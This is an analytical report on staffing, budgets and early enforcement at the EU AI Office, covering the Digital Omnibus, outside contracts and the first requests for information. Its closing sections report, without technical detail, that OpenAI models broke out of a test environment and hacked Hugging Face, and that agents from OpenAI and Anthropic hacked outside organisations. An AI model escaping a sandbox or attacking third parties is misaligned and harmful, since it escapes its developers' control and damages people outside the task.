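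It is also unclear whether the platform team reached 200. The figure of 138 is an average for a year in which staff numbers rose each quarter, and it excludes work that the fee does not cover. Total staff spending suggests an average of about 158 for all work on the law. Of the 80 recruits in 2025, 26 went to Commission offices in the member states rather than to the department in Brussels.

The Commission recruited 131 people in two years on its normal pay scales. Many were lawyers, policy officers and project managers, who are plentiful in Brussels. Low pay is therefore a weak explanation for any shortage in the Regulation and Compliance unit, which needs the same professions. It is a much better explanation for any shortage in the AI Safety unit, which needs people with experience of testing advanced models.

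The cost of Voss's plan was not prohibitive. A full-time post in fee-funded platform supervision cost an average of about €153,000 in 2025, including overheads and social contributions. At that rate, 200 staff would cost about €31 million a year.

It is less clear whether the AI Office needs as many people as the platform team. At the end of 2025 the platform team supervised 24 designated services, with just under six full-time equivalents for each. According to the June 2025 letter, most of the code's obligations would apply to an estimated five to 15 companies. With 200 staff, units A2 and A3 would have had 13 to 40 people per company, and even with the 72 staff they had in July 2026, they had about five to 14. This comparison is rough, because several platforms belong to the same owner and the two units also have other work. But the platform team's size alone does not justify 200 staff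 for the AI Act. Voss would need to show that an AI company takes several times as much work to supervise as a platform. That may well be true, since a provider can release several models a year and each may need new tests.

The platform team's record also suggests that enforcement can be slow even with a larger staff. The team opened its first investigation, into X, in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. In 2025 it also sent more than 80 requests for information and seven sets of preliminary findings. The AI Office had no such caseload that year because it could not yet enforce the rules on models. That was a reason for the Commission to staff the platform team first, but hiring took so long that it was not a reason to delay the AI Office's recruitment until its powers began.

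### The Commission's plans and outside help

The Commission expanded the AI Office during 2025, but its year-end target of 160 staff was for the whole office. According to Politis, Units A2 and A3 together had 71 staff in August 2026, about a third of the number Voss had wanted eight months earlier. The AI Safety unit had about 40 of the 100 people the letter had asked for.

In July 2025 the Commission also launched a tender for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels* reports. The contracts were worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, and were divided into six lots. Four covered risks on the Commission's list of systemic risks, including cyber offence and loss of control, and a fifth covered sociotechnical risk, which arises from how people and institutions use AI.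 For each of these five risks, contractors would develop tests, monitor the risk over time and hold workshops to model how harm could occur. The sixth lot was for software and infrastructure to test models that act as agents.

This was a sensible way to work around the EU's pay scales, because a contractor can offer specialists market salaries. The sum would have paid for about 70 contract agents for one year at the Commission's average cost. It was not unusually large, though, as the platform team spent €14 million on outside expertise and support in 2024 and €9.6 million in 2025, on top of its own staff.

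The contractors were also supposed to write a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessment. This meant the office was buying part of its basic method as well as extra labour, only weeks before the duties on model providers took effect. The tender could relieve the AI Safety unit of some work, but the unit would still need the experts it had failed to hire.

The scientific panel of independent experts could not fill the gap in 2025 either, because its members had not yet taken up their posts. According to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*, their terms began in June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine a model provider. Yoshua Bengio, who now sits on the panel, had joined the British institute's advisory board within 81 days of its founding in 2023.

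## New duties, new posts and the first months of enforcement

In autumn 2025 the AI Office was still up to 35 people short of the 160 it wanted by the end of the year. That November the Commission nevertheless proposed giving it more to supervise, in the Digital Omnibus on AI. This amendment to the AI Act is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to assess staff.

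### What the Digital Omnibus added

The Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of two kinds of AI system, as the Commission explained to member-state diplomats in slides attached to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The first is any system built on a general-purpose model that the same provider developed, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The second is any system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act. National authorities still supervise the rest, including products that one company builds on another company's model. The office must also run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out new systems under supervision.

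The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so it now falls under both laws. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface recommends that the AI Office and the platform team connect their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). That would let the smaller team use some of the larger team's work.

On 6 November, before the proposal became public, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the office planned to hire 53 more people for these duties. According to the Commission's slides from December, the new mandate would take 53 full-time equivalents, but the Commission could cover 15 of them by moving existing staff. The money for new posts would again come from the Digital Europe Programme.

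The Commission also estimated that member states would need 117 full-time equivalents in total if they kept the work, a little over four per country. By these estimates, centralising it would save more than half the labour. One team could plausibly need fewer people than 27 teams that each have to learn how the same chatbot works. But the Commission had an interest in a low figure for itself and a high one for the alternative. Its estimate of 53 for itself also leaves out some work, since national authorities would still help with tasks such as on-site investigations.

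Many national authorities were not ready to take on the work anyway. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their single contact point, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the Omnibus by late May 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #102* (2026). It entered into force in July, days before the office gained its enforcement powers. Christoph had warned in May that the additional responsibilities would worsen the office's shortage of resources.

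The new work will arrive in stages. No AI system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027 at the earliest, so until then the office mainly has to check the systems newly under its supervision for banned practices and transparency. The transparency rules, which require chatbots to identify themselves and providers to mark AI-generated content, took effect on 2 August 2026. A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent followed on 2 December. But the Commission did not expect most of the additional staff until 2027.

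### Where the 38 extra posts come from

The Omnibus request covered 53 posts, including 15 redeployments, so the 38 additional staff that McNeil reported in July 2026 are almost certainly the remainder. Politis likewise reports that the Commission expected about 40 new contract posts in Regulation and Compliance (A2) and AI Safety (A3) during 2027.

In 2025, the Commission calculated that the office would need the 38 posts for duties it did not yet have. The posts therefore keep staffing in line with a larger workload but do little about the shortage that critics had complained of since 2024. Politis nevertheless links the recruitment to concerns that the office had too few staff for its growing responsibilities.

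The number of people left for the two units' existing duties depends on where the 15 redeployed staff come from. The units had 72 people in July 2026 and would have 110 with the new posts. If the Commission takes the 15 from within the units, 57 people remain for the work that 72 did before, whereas bringing them in from elsewhere would keep all 72 on that work. Neither option adds anyone to supervise models.

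The division will be less strict in practice. In its 2026 call for applicants, the Commission seeks technology specialists whose skills are better suited to supervising models than to checking chatbot labels. Someone who has examined a model will also need less time to examine the product built on it. Still, the critics and the Commission would both be wrong to treat the 38 posts as a concession.

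### Staff in post during 2026

Henna Virkkunen gave the figure of more than 40 people in the AI Safety unit in a reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP. Pisonero Hernández reported that Müller had asked, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower number two days before Soares published the Commission's figures. The New York Times gave a figure of about 40 in September, according to Uuk.

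| 2026 | AI Safety (A3) | A2 and A3 together | Whole office | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before August | more than 40 | – | more than 140 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July | 36 | – | – | Stan |
| 30 July | 38 | 72 | 145 | Soares |
| Around 2 August | – | 71 | – | Politis |
| Late September | about 40 | – | – | New York Times, in Uuk |

None of these sources explains why the unit appears to shrink and then grow again. Rounding, departures and different ways of counting trainees or staff on loan could each explain a gap of four or five people. But the table rules out any large expansion of the unit in the months around the start of enforcement.

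The figure of 36 caused more confusion than the small differences did. The headline on Stan's article described the 36-person unit as the one that wields the new powers, although the Regulation and Compliance unit shares that work. By September, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, was telling companies that 36 officials were enforcing the entire Act at European level. That is half the combined staff of the Commission's two units, and it leaves out national authorities.

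In her reply to Müller, Virkkunen also pointed to help from outside the office. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission's digital department, and Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. Such access is useful for judging cyber risks, which are ENISA's field, but less useful for judging loss of control. It also depended on the company's offer, and Virkkunen noted that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, only in August.

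The appointments of Delescluse and Abate resolved one of the critics' most justified complaints, although they came late. Abate's task, as Mätzler notes, is to support model testing and evaluation, but the office launched its tender for outside help with risk assessment before it had an adviser.

### The target of 160

In 2026 a new target replaced the demand for 200 staff. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to AI Founders, eight think tanks working on AI safety and dozens of experts backed the same target in an open letter to the Commission.

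Pour Demain's figure of 160 covers only people who supervise models, while the Commission's own target of 160, which Transformer reported in 2025, covers the whole office. The office could therefore meet the Commission's target and still be far below Pour Demain's.

Pour Demain's target of 160 presumably includes lawyers and case handlers as well as engineers, so it is best compared with the 72 people in both units. Reaching it would mean slightly more than doubling the staff. AI Founders compares the 160 with only the 36 people in the AI Safety unit, which suggests that the think tanks want more than four times the present staff. Even 72 is too high a base, because some of those people work on rules for AI systems, and the Omnibus will increase their share.

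Pour Demain's demand is more moderate than Voss's call for over 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025. It is also achievable at the Commission's usual hiring pace, since going from 72 to 160 means adding 88 people in about four years, and the whole office grew by about 85 between May 2024 and July 2026. Money for the posts and the supply of engineers limit hiring more than the recruitment procedure does.

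Christoph passes on the recommendation without the workload estimate behind it, so we can't tell from it whether 160 is the right number or how many people it takes to supervise one model. Its one advantage over the demands for 200 is that it specifically concerns the supervision of models.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Virkkunen described them that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions on security and safety, and more than 30 companies received questions on copyright.

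The Commission asked companies how they secure their models, and the buildings and machines that house them, against theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests.

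Virkkunen named no companies. She said some providers had not received the security questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. This fits the Commission's guidelines, under which, as Christoph explains, signatories of the Code of Practice enjoy more trust and other providers can expect more requests. It also saves staff time, since the office does not have to formally request information a company has already provided. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company was not sent the questions because it had already answered them well or because it had good relations with the office.

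The office called each letter a "simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request receives a second one and risks a fine only if it ignores that too. A week later, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies meet their obligations.

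Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the requests less simple than their title suggests and wrote that the AI Office "has done its homework". This shows that the office could draft competent questions with the staff it had, although judging the answers is harder.

The copyright requests needed fewer specialists. Officials can check whether a company has published a summary without understanding how its model works, and they can send much the same letter to 30 companies. Starting with these requests makes sense for an office that has more lawyers than engineers to recruit from, but the number of letters is a poor measure of its ability to supervise systemic risk.

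Cases now also reach the office through three channels the Commission has opened, one for complaints from the public, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. These channels give a small team information it could not collect itself, but somebody still has to read each complaint and decide whether to pursue it. AI Founders expects enforcement to depend on complaints for some years.

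Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began in August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The later deadline moves part of the office's first-year work to 2027, when the office will also be training its new recruits.

By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. By early December, no formal model evaluation or fine under the new powers had become public. The lack of a fine after four months doesn't show whether the office has enough staff, since the much larger platform team took two years to issue its first. The lack of an evaluation is stronger evidence of a shortage, because evaluations require the office's scarcest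 staff, but it could also mean that companies answered the office's questions adequately.

### Reactions to the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

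The Commission disputes the first part. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed incidents of its own, had each informed the Commission before the incidents became public. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Benifei therefore seems to have been wrong about what the Commission knew. The Commission still depended on the companies to tell it, as any regulator outside a laboratory would. The office did not have the powers until 2 August, and it used them three weeks later.

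Voss, a critic for more than two years, went further. According to Uuk's summary, he said on a POLITICO podcast that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing developments and that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Voss belongs to the same German party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, so party rivalry alone does not explain his criticism. It was also broader than his 2024 demand, because even an office with 200 staff could work slowly if every important decision had to pass through the Commission's hierarchy.

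A paper covered in Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) proposes a European digital agency to make the EU's existing digital rules work in practice. In December 2025, member states had asked the Commission whether the AI Office's new role required an agency. The Commission rejected the idea, replying that it already enforces competition law and other digital laws itself, and that the independence requirements for national market surveillance authorities do not apply to the office. An agency might be more independent of the Commission's trade and industrial policy, but it would do less about pay, because EU agencies normally employ people under the same staff rules as the Commission.

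Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang of the New York Times identified a problem that neither more staff nor a new agency would solve. After more than 20 interviews, they found that the hack fell into a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing that a developer does before it releases a model. They also reported that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement, but their article, as Uuk summarises it, treats the exemption as a separate obstacle.

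The exemption may not cover the whole incident, because one of the two models involved, OpenAI's flagship Sol, had already been released. A provider has to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of a model it has placed on the market, and the Commission could argue that this duty continues while the company runs further tests on the model. Such a case would need good lawyers, and a larger Regulation and Compliance unit could help. For an unreleased model, Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act again before the office could do much, however many people it employed.
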